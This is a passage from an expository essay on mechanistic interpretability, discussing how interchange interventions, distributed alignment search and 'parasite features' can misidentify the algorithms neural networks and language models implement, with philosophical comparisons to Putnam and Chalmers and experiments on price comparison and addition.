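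In another experiment, which is harder to dismiss, networks judged three pairs of objects and had to answer "true" if the middle pair matched and at least one of the other pairs did too. One algorithm for this task checks whether the first and middle pairs both match and whether the middle and last pairs both match, then answers "true" if either holds. Another checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one outer pair does, then answers "true" if both hold. Sutter and colleagues trained one network so that chosen units in its second layer behaved like the first algorithm's variables under interventions, and trained another to match the second algorithm in the same way. Both networks answered more than 99.9% of ordinary questions correctly.

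With rotations, each network matched its own algorithm perfectly in that layer but matched the rival only partly, with an IIA of about 0.75 in one case and 0.65 in the other. With non-linear maps, both algorithms matched both networks almost perfectly. The researchers knew which algorithm each network used because they had put it there, but they could not have identified it with the more powerful non-linear test.

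### Less for the map to do

The complexity of the map needed to pass the test may still be informative. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters begins to do the name task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers gave a nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only as training went on. Rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy. Simpler maps also gradually caught up during training in the networks that compare pairs, but on a smaller scale.

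A natural interpretation is that training teaches the model to do nearly all of the computation that the map would otherwise do. Sutter and colleagues find this idea intuitive, along with the conclusion that the model stores the variable linearly, but they admit that they cannot support the intuition with an argument. The rotations also sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy on the task, so even they may have been learning part of the task.

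### Rocks, walls and Chalmers's reply

Philosophers ran into a similar problem decades earlier. Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical object carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. In outline, the argument is that we can label an object's physical states to match the steps of any such computation. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of physical states. If a program goes through states A, B and A, we label the rock's first state "A", the next "B" and the one after that "A". The rock never returns to exactly the same state, so no state needs two different labels. Searle argued in 1992 that on such a view a wall has enough moving molecules to be running the word processor WordStar.

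David Chalmers replied in 1996 that these labels are not enough, because a computation determines what would have happened from other starting states, and the labels on the rock don't cover those. The state of a real computation also usually has several components, like the registers of the 6502. Chalmers required each component to correspond to its own part of the physical system, with the right causal relations between the parts.

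Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger version of the triviality argument, because its maps meet these demands and every algorithm for the task still passes. Matched interventions are claims about what would have happened, and the map gives each variable its own coordinate, which an experimenter can change while leaving the others alone.

Part of Chalmers's reply still holds against the examples of the rock and the wall, because the theorem applies only to systems that give the right answers, and a rock can't complete a sentence about Anna and Ben. The theorem therefore makes it trivial to claim that a system computes a function by a particular method, but not that it computes the function at all.

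The requirement for separate parts works only if something other than the map determines what counts as a part. If the parts must be a network's own units, the lookup table no longer qualifies, since each of its coordinates depends on the whole layer. But this would also exclude many genuine cases, because trained networks seldom keep their variables in separate units. We need some way other than intervention to determine which re-descriptions pick out real parts, because all the re-descriptions in question pass the intervention tests.

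Geiger and colleagues mention philosophers who would use an independent theory of content to narrow the choice of mappings, accepting only those on which the parts already represent the right things. This reverses the inheritance argument of the previous section, in which h3 and h4 got their content from the variable they implement. If a layer implements every algorithm for the task, it inherits too much content. For example, the same coordinate would mean both that the faces match and that the count so far is two. A theory that begins with content avoids this problem, but it has to get the content from somewhere other than the algorithm.

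### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Rival explanations can also arise without flexible maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines a network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, which is small enough for a computer to try nearly every possible explanation.

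Méloux and colleagues first found 85 circuits, which are parts of the network that still compute XOR correctly with everything else removed. They then looked for ways to interpret every unit in each circuit as a logic gate. Suppose a unit adds the two inputs, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. The unit is an OR gate if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", but an AND gate if we count only 2 as "on". Both readings fit the unit's activity, and the choice affects how we can read the units after it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

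They also worked in the opposite direction, as DAS does, by starting with an algorithm and looking for its variables in the network. They tried only two algorithms for XOR. Searching through groups of units, they found 159 ways to match the variables with an IIA of 1, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

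The totals are less alarming than they look. The 45,543 interpretations only had to fit the units' activity, and nobody tested them with interchange interventions. The paper also counts two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, although a value that passes through two layers can legitimately be found in both. And XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so there are few ways to tell rival explanations apart. Still, two different algorithms matched the same network perfectly, without any rotation of its units.

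Méloux and colleagues ask whether this matters. Physicists describe the same motions with both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which make identical predictions, and a researcher who only wants to predict or control a network may not care which of two explanations is right. Researchers who do care can't reliably settle the question by choosing the simplest explanation. In these experiments, that criterion didn't narrow the candidates to one, and one extra unit is a weak reason to reject an entirely different algorithm.

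Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond by asking only whether two models work in the same way, which is easier than identifying how they work. Their method makes variants of each model by altering components that don't affect the behaviour of interest. It then checks whether a model's hidden states resemble those of its own variants more closely than those of the other model, allowing for linear transformations. If they don't, the two models count as equivalent.

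Sun and Toneva tested the method on networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six solutions and made 100 networks for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the four solutions that begin by sorting had an average similarity of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with the two that count. On the name task, the similarity between Pythia models and models from the GPT-2 family was only 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the families, which fits earlier studies of their circuits. The method can therefore support the claim that two models use the same algorithm without anyone having to choose among rival descriptions of that algorithm. But it relies on linear comparisons and doesn't show what any component represents.

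### Which maps should count?

The obvious way to avoid the theorem is to allow only linear maps. The proof then no longer works, and in experiments, Sutter and colleagues could use rotations to tell which algorithm they had trained into a network. But the restriction is hard to justify without assuming that networks store information linearly, which is partly what researchers use these methods to find out. Some small networks certainly store variables in ways that no rotation can separate.

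It is unclear how often this happens in large language models. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in a pretrained one in 2025. Some examples are less of a problem than they seem. No single direction can capture the circle on which language models place the days of the week, for instance, but a rotation can isolate the two directions in which the circle lies. Linear maps don't guarantee a correct result either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that they can link directions that are unrelated in the model's normal operation.

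Another option is to allow complex maps but penalize their complexity. Researchers had a similar debate about probes. A probe's loss gives a lower bound on the information in a hidden state, so if the aim is to measure information, a more powerful probe can only help. But if each input produces a different hidden state, that state carries all the information in the input, and a powerful enough probe could extract any of it, whether or not the network does. A high score may then reflect the probe's abilities more than the network's.

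Sutter and colleagues recall several proposals from that debate. Hewitt and Liang (2019) controlled for a probe's capacity to memorise. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) measured the trade-off between accuracy and complexity directly. Voita and Titov (2020) judged probes by description length, so a more complex probe scores better only if its predictions improve enough to offset the added complexity. None of these proposals settled the debate, and the same problem arises for alignment maps. If a rotation matches one algorithm with an IIA of 0.95 and a two-layer map matches another with an IIA of 1.00, nobody has a principled way to decide whether the extra accuracy justifies the extra layers. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, and favour linear maps where there is independent reason to expect the model to store information linearly.

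Neither remedy helps with the XOR network, where the rival algorithms matched under the simplest map there is.

Geiger and colleagues respond in a third way, by accepting the theorem's conclusion. Someone with the lookup table can set the algorithm's variables and get the predicted answers. If causal explanation is about control and what would happen under interventions, nothing is wrong with the map. They are therefore inclined to agree that the network implements the algorithm, but they deny that every true claim of this kind explains much. A table of known cases doesn't help predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. For instance, the map for the untrained Pythia model failed on sentences with new names.

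This keeps the definition of implementation simple but weakens the inheritance argument. If a network implements every algorithm for its task, a component can't have a variable's content just because it plays that variable's causal role under some map. Geiger and colleagues tie claims about representation to the explainer's aims, which makes it reasonable to ignore the lookup table but also seems to make what a component represents depend partly on what somebody wants to predict. A fuel gauge is about the petrol in the tank even if nobody is trying to predict the needle. Anyone who thinks a network's states can be about things in the same way will want a reason to reject the lookup table that doesn't depend on the researcher's interests.

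## Features assembled from unrelated directions

Restricting the search to linear maps rules out the lookup table, but a linear map can still produce a variable that the network doesn't use. In *Parasite Features*, published in November 2026, Sutter and colleagues show how a map can assemble such a variable, which they call a parasite feature, from two directions. The first, the discriminative direction, separates the inputs into two groups. Its value is always above some positive threshold for one group and below the matching negative threshold for the other. The second, the steering direction, makes the network give one kind of answer when its value is high enough and the other kind when it is low enough. A map that joins the two can make the output depend on the group during an intervention, even if the output never depends on the group when the network runs normally.

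### A gender unit with no connections

Suppose one number in a language model's hidden state controls verb agreement, so that positive values lead to a singular verb such as "is" and negative values to a plural one such as "are". Sutter and colleagues imagine adding a unit to the same layer. The unit is −1 when the subject is masculine and 1 when it is feminine, and it has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

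If we write the gender unit first and the verb number second, "The man next to the counter" might have the state (−1, 0.5) and "The woman next to the counter" the state (1, 0.5). Both lead to "is". Now suppose a researcher wants to test the absurd hypothesis that feminine subjects cause plural verbs, and picks the direction (1, −1)/√2, which lies at 45 degrees to both units. The man's state has the value (−1 − 0.5)/√2 = −1.06 along this direction, and the woman's has (1 − 0.5)/√2 = 0.35. To copy the woman's value into the man's sentence, the researcher adds the difference, 1.41, times the direction, which comes to (1, −1):

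(−1, 0.5) + (1, −1) = (0, −0.5).

The second number is now negative, so the model continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". Copying the other way gives (0, 1.5) and a singular verb. Both results match the hypothesis, although the model never uses gender to choose a verb. Information passed from the gender unit to the verb number only because the researcher's direction included both.

Two further swaps would expose this parasite. If the researcher copies both numbers, the man's sentence gets the state (1, 0.5), which is the woman's own state and leads to "is". If the researcher copies the component from one feminine sentence into another, the verb stays singular, whereas the hypothesis predicts a plural. This second prediction fails because the model doesn't follow the gender rule even without a swap, which running the model would also reveal. Parasites are harder to detect when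 the model already gives the answers that the hypothesis predicts.

### Reading along one direction and writing along another

With a rotation, as in DAS, the researcher reads a value along some direction and writes the change along the same direction. A general linear map allows two different directions, r for reading and w for writing:

h_new = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w.

The expression in the outer brackets is the difference between the two states along r. The map has to satisfy r · w = 1, but w can otherwise be as long as the researcher likes, so it can amplify a small difference. Suppose the gender unit takes only the values −0.1 and 0.1. The best that any rotation can do is to lower the verb number by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.4, which leaves the verb singular. But with r = (1, 0) and w = (1, −5), the swap gives

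(−0.1, 0.5) + 0.2 × (1, −5) = (0.1, −0.5),

and the verb becomes plural.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the two groups are far enough apart compared with the variation inside each group. The map must amplify enough to push a state over the threshold when the source comes from the other group, but not when it comes from the same group. If the gender unit varied between 0.08 and 0.12 for feminine subjects, for instance, a swap between two of them would move the verb number by at most 0.2, too little to change the verb. A second theorem covers rotations and requires the groups to be further apart than the steering direction's natural range, because a rotation can't amplify.

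The proofs have a gap that also appears in the toy example. They show that swaps within a group leave the output unchanged. But the unchanged output matches the algorithm's only if the network already gave the algorithm's answers, and the stated conditions don't require that.

### Gender and verb number in Pythia-1B

In the experiments, Sutter and colleagues used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. It rotates the whole hidden state, takes the first two coordinates, and stretches the plane they form by different amounts along two perpendicular axes. The researchers then swap the first coordinate. If the stretch is strong, this can amount to reading along one diagonal of the plane and writing along the other.

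They first tried the gender rule on Pythia-1B, which is larger than the Pythia models in the previous section, using only sentences with singular subjects. They trained the map on 400 pairs of sentences so that a feminine source would favour a plural verb in a masculine sentence, and a masculine source would favour a singular verb in a feminine sentence. Swaps within a gender were meant to change nothing. On 50 new pairs, the map had a strong effect in many layers, most of all in layer 4. Plain rotations also had some effect, but it was less consistent.

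Two other models gave different results. In Qwen2-1.5B, a swap at the best layer raised the odds of the intended verb form by a factor of about 17 with the stretch and 8 without it (scores of 2.8 and 2.0 on a natural log scale). In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map reached a factor of about 12 (a score of 2.5). An ordinary rotation may therefore be enough to find a parasite in some models.

To examine the map's result in Pythia-1B, the researchers chose points all over the stretched plane, moved the state of a random test sentence to each one, and recorded how the probabilities of singular and plural verbs changed. The masculine and feminine sentences formed two clusters separated along one diagonal, both in a region where the verb probabilities hardly changed. The regions where moving a state made the verb singular or plural lay along the other diagonal. So moving a masculine sentence to where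 the feminine sentences were had little effect on the verb, as in the toy example when the researcher copies both numbers.

For comparison, they trained the same kind of map on ordinary number agreement, where the subject's number does determine the verb. It worked best in layer 2, with a score of 4.3, a factor of about 74. Singular and plural sentences each lay in the region that produces the matching verb form. A single direction could both separate the inputs and steer the output. The check therefore doesn't reject everything this kind of map finds.

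### The carry in two-digit addition

A parasite can also resemble a variable that researchers expect to find, whereas no researcher would seriously propose that gender controls verb number. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, hypothesises that language models add two-digit numbers the way children learn to at school, by adding the ones digits, carrying a one if the total exceeds nine, and adding it to the tens. To test this, a researcher might run a model on 27 + 64, which has a carry, and copy in the carry variable from 18 + 11, which does not. If the model uses that variable, its answer should change from 91 to 81. *MIB* acknowledges that the models may contain no such variable, and a search using rotations did not find one in Llama 3.1 8B, even though the model gets more than 99% of the sums right.

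When a simple map fails, researchers can try a more flexible one. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on the benchmark, describes substantial improvements from methods with non-linear components. But for addition, the benchmark scores methods by their IIA, so a parasite could score as well as a real variable.

Sutter and colleagues trained their rotation and stretch on 34,400 pairs of sums and tested them on another 1,000. The combination worked far better than rotation alone, and worked best in layer 20. Yet the geometric check gave the same pattern as for gender. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, within a region where the answer didn't change. The other diagonal led to regions where the answer rose or fell by ten. Moving a sum without a carry to where the sums with carries lie therefore left the answer unchanged,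 when it should have added ten if the model were reading its carry from this plane.

The researchers then trained the map to make the same difference between sums change the answer by each number from 1 to 9 instead of by ten. It succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every number. Addition has no carry that changes the answer by seven, so these results make the success with ten much less impressive. They are good evidence that the map could connect the carry information to whatever steering direction the researchers chose.

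Finally, they ablated the plane in layer 20, and the model's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random planes instead gave an average of 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points, so the supposed carry plane mattered only slightly more than most. Of the 100 possible pairs of ones digits, 45 add up to ten or more, so a model that had lost its only record of the carry should get many sums wrong.

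These results don't rule out a carry variable in Llama. As Sutter and colleagues point out, Llama might store one non-linearly. It could also have used a carry in an earlier layer, leaving information in layer 20 that the model no longer uses.

Parasites don't seem hard to find. In another experiment with Llama, the researchers made the topic of a review control the sentiment the model assigned to it. Copying the component from "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" into "The concert was impressive and rewarding" was supposed to make the model call the review negative. On new sentences, swaps between food and entertainment multiplied the odds of the intended label over the other by 37 on average, although swaps within a topic also shifted the odds.

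### The dispute over dormant directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a related problem. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is disconnected, meaning it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Suppose a researcher runs the network on input 1 and replaces the hidden state's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the one from a run on input 5. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the third unit, which actually carries the signal, gives the same output.

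Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, on the task of naming the person who receives an object. Each layer contains a block of 3,072 neurons that adds its output to a hidden state of 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the block's dimensions have no effect on anything later. Earlier work had found that the block in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to the task. Yet DAS found a direction in this block that, when swapped, reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. After the researchers removed the part of the direction that lay in the dimensions with no later effect, swapping it reduced the preference by only 13.5%. Swapping the whole block increased the preference by 8%. They also found such directions after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

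They also found a direction in the hidden state itself, just after layer 8, that passed the same tests. Swapping it reduced the preference by 141%, so the model now tended to prefer the wrong name. The reduction was still 128% after a comparable removal, and it was 124% when they swapped the whole hidden state.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion", arguing that hidden states naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction can have a disconnected part too. In the toy network, removing that part from the third unit's direction leaves only 20% of the direction's effect, and the swap above would give 1.8 instead of 5. Removing it also shortens the direction. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling the direction to its original length, as Makelov and colleagues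 do, makes the loss even larger, but in the toy network it restores the output to 5. Rescaling does the same for the misleading direction, so the test still can't distinguish the two in this network.

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. The swap in layer 8 changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of almost half is still large for one component, because three such components would be enough to change the answer. They had conceded that the distinction between the misleading and faithful directions is artificial in the toy network, since the two swap roles when its hidden units are described in rotated coordinates. Their case depends on treating blocks of neurons as real parts of the model, so it faces the same question that Chalmers's reply to Putnam does about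 what counts as a part.

Some of these objections don't apply to parasite features. A real language model needs gender to choose between "he" and "she", and it regularly uses the direction that controls verb number, so it doesn't help to point out that faithful directions may have disconnected parts. The addition results aren't weak either, since the maps that changed the answer by 1 to 9 nearly always succeeded. Sutter and colleagues treat the earlier illusions as a special case of parasite features.

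### States outside the network's normal range

In the first gender example, the swap left the gender unit at 0, a value it has for neither masculine nor feminine subjects. Interventions often produce states like this, which the network doesn't normally reach. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric reason. Suppose a network's states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. The researchers tested three common methods, including a variant of DAS, and found that each produced states outside the normal range.

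Such states can be harmless, for example if they differ from normal ones only in ways that later layers ignore. They can also activate parts of a network that are otherwise silent. In one of their examples, inputs belong to class A or class B, and one unit computes

ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3 − x4).

The states for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is 0 for all four. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), the unit rises to 0.5, and the network outputs "A". The intervention appears to work, but it relies on a unit that is never active for a real A. Such a change can also have no visible effect until the context changes, and nobody can test every context.

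*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports a related problem with circuits. Researchers usually judge a circuit by replacing the signals outside it, but this also changes the conditions in which the circuit operates. The resulting scores sometimes favoured a circuit that was worse at reproducing the original model's behaviour.

Checking for abnormal states would not expose every parasite. In the example with amplification, the swap ended at (0.1, −0.5), which is the model's normal state for "The women next to the counter". A training penalty that Grant and colleagues tested might do better, because it pulls the altered state towards the average of real states with the values that the algorithm assigns after the swap. If all the real feminine subjects are singular, that average is (0.1, 0.5), so the penalty would work against the parasite. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small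 penalty brought the altered states closer to normal ones without lowering IIA. Neither paper reports trying the penalty on parasites, and Grant and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell harmful departures from normal states from harmless ones.

### When are two directions unrelated?

A parasite feature joins directions that are "causally independent", a term Sutter and colleagues use informally. They offer two conditions that should usually be enough for independence. First, the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, such as a subject's gender and a verb's number, which a competent model should handle separately. Second, the directions don't interact in the model's computation, so moving along the discriminative direction doesn't affect where the steering direction changes the output.

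The first condition relies on an assumption about how a competent model works, which is part of what the experiment is meant to test. A model could have learned to use an irrelevant property as a clue. The condition also doesn't apply to the carry, since the carry is relevant to the tens digit. The argument for the carry has to rest on the geometry, the other target numbers and the ablation.

The second condition is closer to what we want to know, but it is hard to verify. Perpendicular directions suggest independence but don't prove it. In the network that compares two pairs, B1 and B2 can lie along perpendicular directions, yet the answer depends on both together. Sutter and colleagues also note that two directions might influence each other while another mechanism in the model compensates.

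The ablation is also hard to interpret because other components may compensate for what it removes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which this happens after researchers remove an attention layer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such repair in several models across ordinary text, though it was imperfect and noisy. A model's accuracy may therefore hardly change even if it had been using the removed component. Sutter and colleagues accept that the small drop in accuracy is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use the plane. Their comparison with random planes can't settle the question, because removing something the model doesn't need leaves nothing to compensate for.

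*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) mentions a method for finding backups, in which researchers remove the main components and then look for others whose removal now does more damage than before. Sutter and colleagues removed the supposed carry plane only on its own, so they could have missed a second copy of the carry elsewhere in the model.

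## Comparing prices in a language model

The maps in the parasite experiments worked on new examples, but only on ones of the same form as before. A stricter test changes the form of the input and checks whether a located variable still behaves as it should. Much of the work on this builds on *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), which searched for a price-comparison algorithm inside Alpaca, an instruction-following language model with 7 billion parameters.

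The prompt tells Alpaca to say yes if an item costs between, for example, 2.00 and 6.00 dollars and no otherwise, then gives the item's price. Wu and colleagues kept every amount below 10 dollars and set the two bounds 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart, because Alpaca made too many errors with narrower or wider ranges. Within these limits, it answered 85% of the questions correctly.

### Four algorithms for one question

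The researchers proposed four algorithms. One has a variable for whether the price is above the lower bound, and compares the price with the upper bound in the final step. Another has a variable for each of the two comparisons. A third finds the midpoint between the bounds and outputs yes if the price is within half the range's width of it. The last treats the two bounds as a single variable and checks the price against it at the end.

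All four always give the right answer, so we have to swap values between questions to tell them apart. Suppose the base question has bounds of 2.00 and 6.00 and a price of 4.00, so the answer is yes, and the source question has bounds of 3.00 and 7.00 and a price of 1.00, so the answer is no. If we copy the value of "above the lower bound" from the source, the answer to the base question should change to no. If we copy the midpoint instead, 5.00 replaces 4.00. The price is then 1.00 away from the midpoint, which is within the permitted 2.00, so the answer should still be yes.

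To find the variables, Wu and colleagues extended DAS so that it also learns how many directions each variable needs. They searched 7 of Alpaca's 32 layers, at every token from the price to the end of the prompt, and reported the best of three runs.

| Variable in the algorithm | Answer after the example swap | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price above the lower bound | no | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
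| One variable for each bound | no, if we swap the lower one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Midpoint of the bounds | yes | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| The two bounds together | yes | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The scores of the last two algorithms are unimpressive compared with those of random rotations. The first two algorithms fit much better, and they are compatible, since the second only makes explicit a comparison that the first leaves to the final step. The comparisons seem to be complete by about layer 10, at the position just after the price in the prompt, and Alpaca later copies them to the prompt's last token. An IIA of 0.90 is higher than Alpaca's own accuracy, which is possible because a swap can put the model in a better state than the one it reached on its own. Wu and colleagues add that Alpaca might also implement other algorithms that they didn't think to test.

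### New bounds and new words

Wu and colleagues then kept the rotation fixed and changed the prompts. In one test, they trained the rotation on questions with bounds of $5.49 and $8.49 and tested it on questions with bounds of $2.51 and $5.51. The IIA was 0.94 on the old bounds and 0.95 on the new ones.

This rules out the possibility that the directions only represent whether a price is above 5.49 dollars, rather than whether it is above the lower bound. During training, the two conditions were always true of the same prices, but with the new bounds they differ. If we copy the variable from a question about a price of 4.00 into one about a price of 1.00, the answer should change from no to yes, because 4.00 is above the new lower bound. If the directions only encoded whether a price was above 5.49, they would have the same value for both prices, and the swap would not change the answer.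 Many such swaps would fail, and the IIA would drop.

Other changes also had little effect. The IIA was 0.83 both when the researchers put irrelevant sentences before the instruction and when they asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No". Changing the answer words did lower the scores in the top layers at the last token, where the directions probably have more to do with the words of the answer than with the comparison.

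A control search on an untrained model of the same design found directions with an IIA of up to 0.69, little better than the 0.66 from always giving the most common answer. The IIA of these directions fell to zero on every transfer test. Changing the prompts is therefore a useful check for overfitted maps.

### Predicting a model's mistakes

Locating a variable might also help predict when a model will go wrong. Huang, Tao and colleagues tested this on five tasks, mainly with Llama 3 8B, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025). The tasks were the price question, working out who receives an object, naming the country a city is in, answering multiple-choice exam questions, and obeying an instruction to hide all knowledge of Harry Potter. For each task, they took an algorithm from earlier research and located its variables using familiar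 prompts. They then changed something in the prompts that shouldn't affect the answer. On the price question, a new currency symbol lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%, and typos lowered it to 80%.

Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, copies the variable from the new prompt into several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly. Suppose the new prompt asks whether an item at £5 costs between £3 and £8. The price is above the lower bound, so copying that variable into a prompt that asks whether a 2-dollar item costs between 4 and 9 dollars should change the answer from no to yes. The score is the share of familiar prompts for which the model then gives the answer the algorithm predicts. A high score suggests that the model has put the new prompt into the form its usual algorithm needs, and so will probably answer it correctly.

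A second method, value probing, trains a classifier to read the variable's value from the located directions. If the classifier's confidence is low, because the state lies near the border between "above" and "below" or far from both, the method predicts that the language model will make a mistake.

Huang and colleagues compared these with two common approaches. One uses the probability the model gives to its own answer as a measure of confidence. The other trains a probe to distinguish the hidden states that precede right answers from those that precede wrong ones. The measure of success, AUC-ROC, is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gets 0.5. These are the results for the price question:

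| Method | Familiar prompts | New currency symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence (best version) | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the last token of the prompt | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the located variables | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Value probing | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.91 | 0.86 |

The probe on the last token was among the best methods on familiar prompts but lost most of its advantage over guessing when the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation lost much less, was the best method in 8 of the 10 altered settings, and improved on earlier methods by about 14% on average. On the task with cities, the researchers put two examples from a single country at the start of the prompt. Confidence and simulation both scored 0.93 when that country was Vietnam, which hardly affected the model's accuracy. With Suriname, which greatly reduced accuracy, confidence fell to 0.74 while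 simulation stayed at 0.93.

Some details weaken the result. A simpler version of the simulation, which scores the first words of the reply instead of looking for a yes or no, reached only 0.62 with the new currency. On longer passages from Harry Potter, the model's confidence was a better predictor, at 0.93 compared with 0.86. On the price question, anyone who can work out the variable's correct value from the prompt could also work out the correct answer and check the model's reply against it. The price results are therefore more useful as evidence about the variable than as a practical way to catch errors.

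### Why transfer might matter for meaning

Geiger and colleagues connect results like these to the question of what a component represents. They start from the purpose of explanation. We almost always want an explanation to cover more than the inputs already tested, so a claim about what a component represents should help us predict what the system will do with other inputs.

Geiger and colleagues return to the puzzle with two pairs of objects. If a child solves it with shapes and faces, we might suppose that some state in the child's mind represents that two things are the same. We would then expect the child to solve it with arrows pointing up or down too. If the child fails with arrows, they conclude that the state represents at best "sameness within some limited domain". They attribute a strict version of this idea to Nicholas Shea, who argued in 2007 that we are justified in calling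 something a representation only if it plays a pivotal role in how the system generalises. They consider this requirement sensible when the aim is to predict unseen cases.

For prices, the argument is that "above the lower bound" describes the directions better than "in the state that these 1,000 prompts in dollars produce" because it makes predictions about other prompts. It implies that a £5 item with bounds of £3 and £8 will put the directions in the same state as the equivalent question in dollars, and that rewording the question will make no difference. The lookup table from the theorem implies nothing about pounds if all its entries are in dollars. This is a better reason to reject the table than convenience, because whether the directions enter the right state when prices are in pounds is a fact about the model, even if people may care about pounds only because they want predictions.

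### Larger numbers and larger amounts

Predictions can succeed even if the proposed content is wrong, because the directions might represent something else that goes along with it in both the old and new prompts. The currency test has this weakness because Huang and colleagues changed the symbol on all three amounts. (They call the new symbol a lira sign, but the prompts they print have £.) A model that ignored currencies and compared only the numbers would still get every answer right, so the test can't distinguish "this number is larger than that one" from "this costs more than that".

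Mixed units can. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. Here the larger number belongs to the smaller length. On a logarithmic scale to base 10, the correct comparison is the sum of two differences:

log(110 / 1.2) + log(0.01 / 1) = 1.96 − 2 = −0.04.

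The first term compares the numbers and the second the units. The total is just below zero, so 1.2 m is slightly longer.

The models did well when the total was far from zero and badly when it was close. Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model preferred one answer to the other. For lengths that differed by a factor of less than about 1.6, the correct total explained only 2% of the variation in its preference. Two facts alone, which number was larger and which unit was larger, explained 76%. The model seems to rely on these two rough clues instead of converting both lengths to the same unit.

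They also used DAS and found that swapping the difference in numbers and the difference in units worked better than swapping the two converted lengths. This supports the way they divided up the variables, but it is weaker evidence for rough clues than it might seem, because the algorithm they tested adds the two exact differences and always gives the right answer. The case for rough clues depends on the model's errors.

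Neither price study mixed currencies or units within a question. Someone could ask the model whether an item priced at 300 cents costs between 2 and 5 dollars. If the located directions then indicated "above the upper bound", they would represent a relation between numbers, and describing them in terms of cost would have claimed too much.

### Variables that work for some inputs

Average scores can also hide a confusion between a variable and something that often coincides with it. If every price in a test is below the upper bound, "above the lower bound" is true exactly when the answer is yes, so swaps between those questions can't distinguish the two. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find such cases. They take pairs of inputs, record whether the swap works in both directions, and look for large groups in which at least 98% of the pairs succeed.

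A small GPT-2 model was trained to answer "true" if conditions 1 and 2 both hold, or if condition 3 holds. DAS found a place in the model that matched the final answer with an IIA of about 0.78. Sorting the inputs showed that the match held mainly when conditions 1 and 2 were not both true. For those inputs, the answer depends only on condition 3, so a component that tracks condition 3 can be mistaken for one that tracks the answer.

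In another experiment, they examined directions in Llama 3.1 8B that were supposed to represent the language spoken in a city. The overall IIA was only 14%, but it was about 98% when both cities were English-speaking or both were Spanish-speaking. The high scores don't support even a narrow content such as "English is spoken here", because a swap between cities with the same language should leave the language unchanged, and directions that carry no information about language would pass that test too. High accuracy on a restricted set of cities is evidence for a narrow content only if some of the swaps within that set should change the answer.

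### From one set of prompts to another

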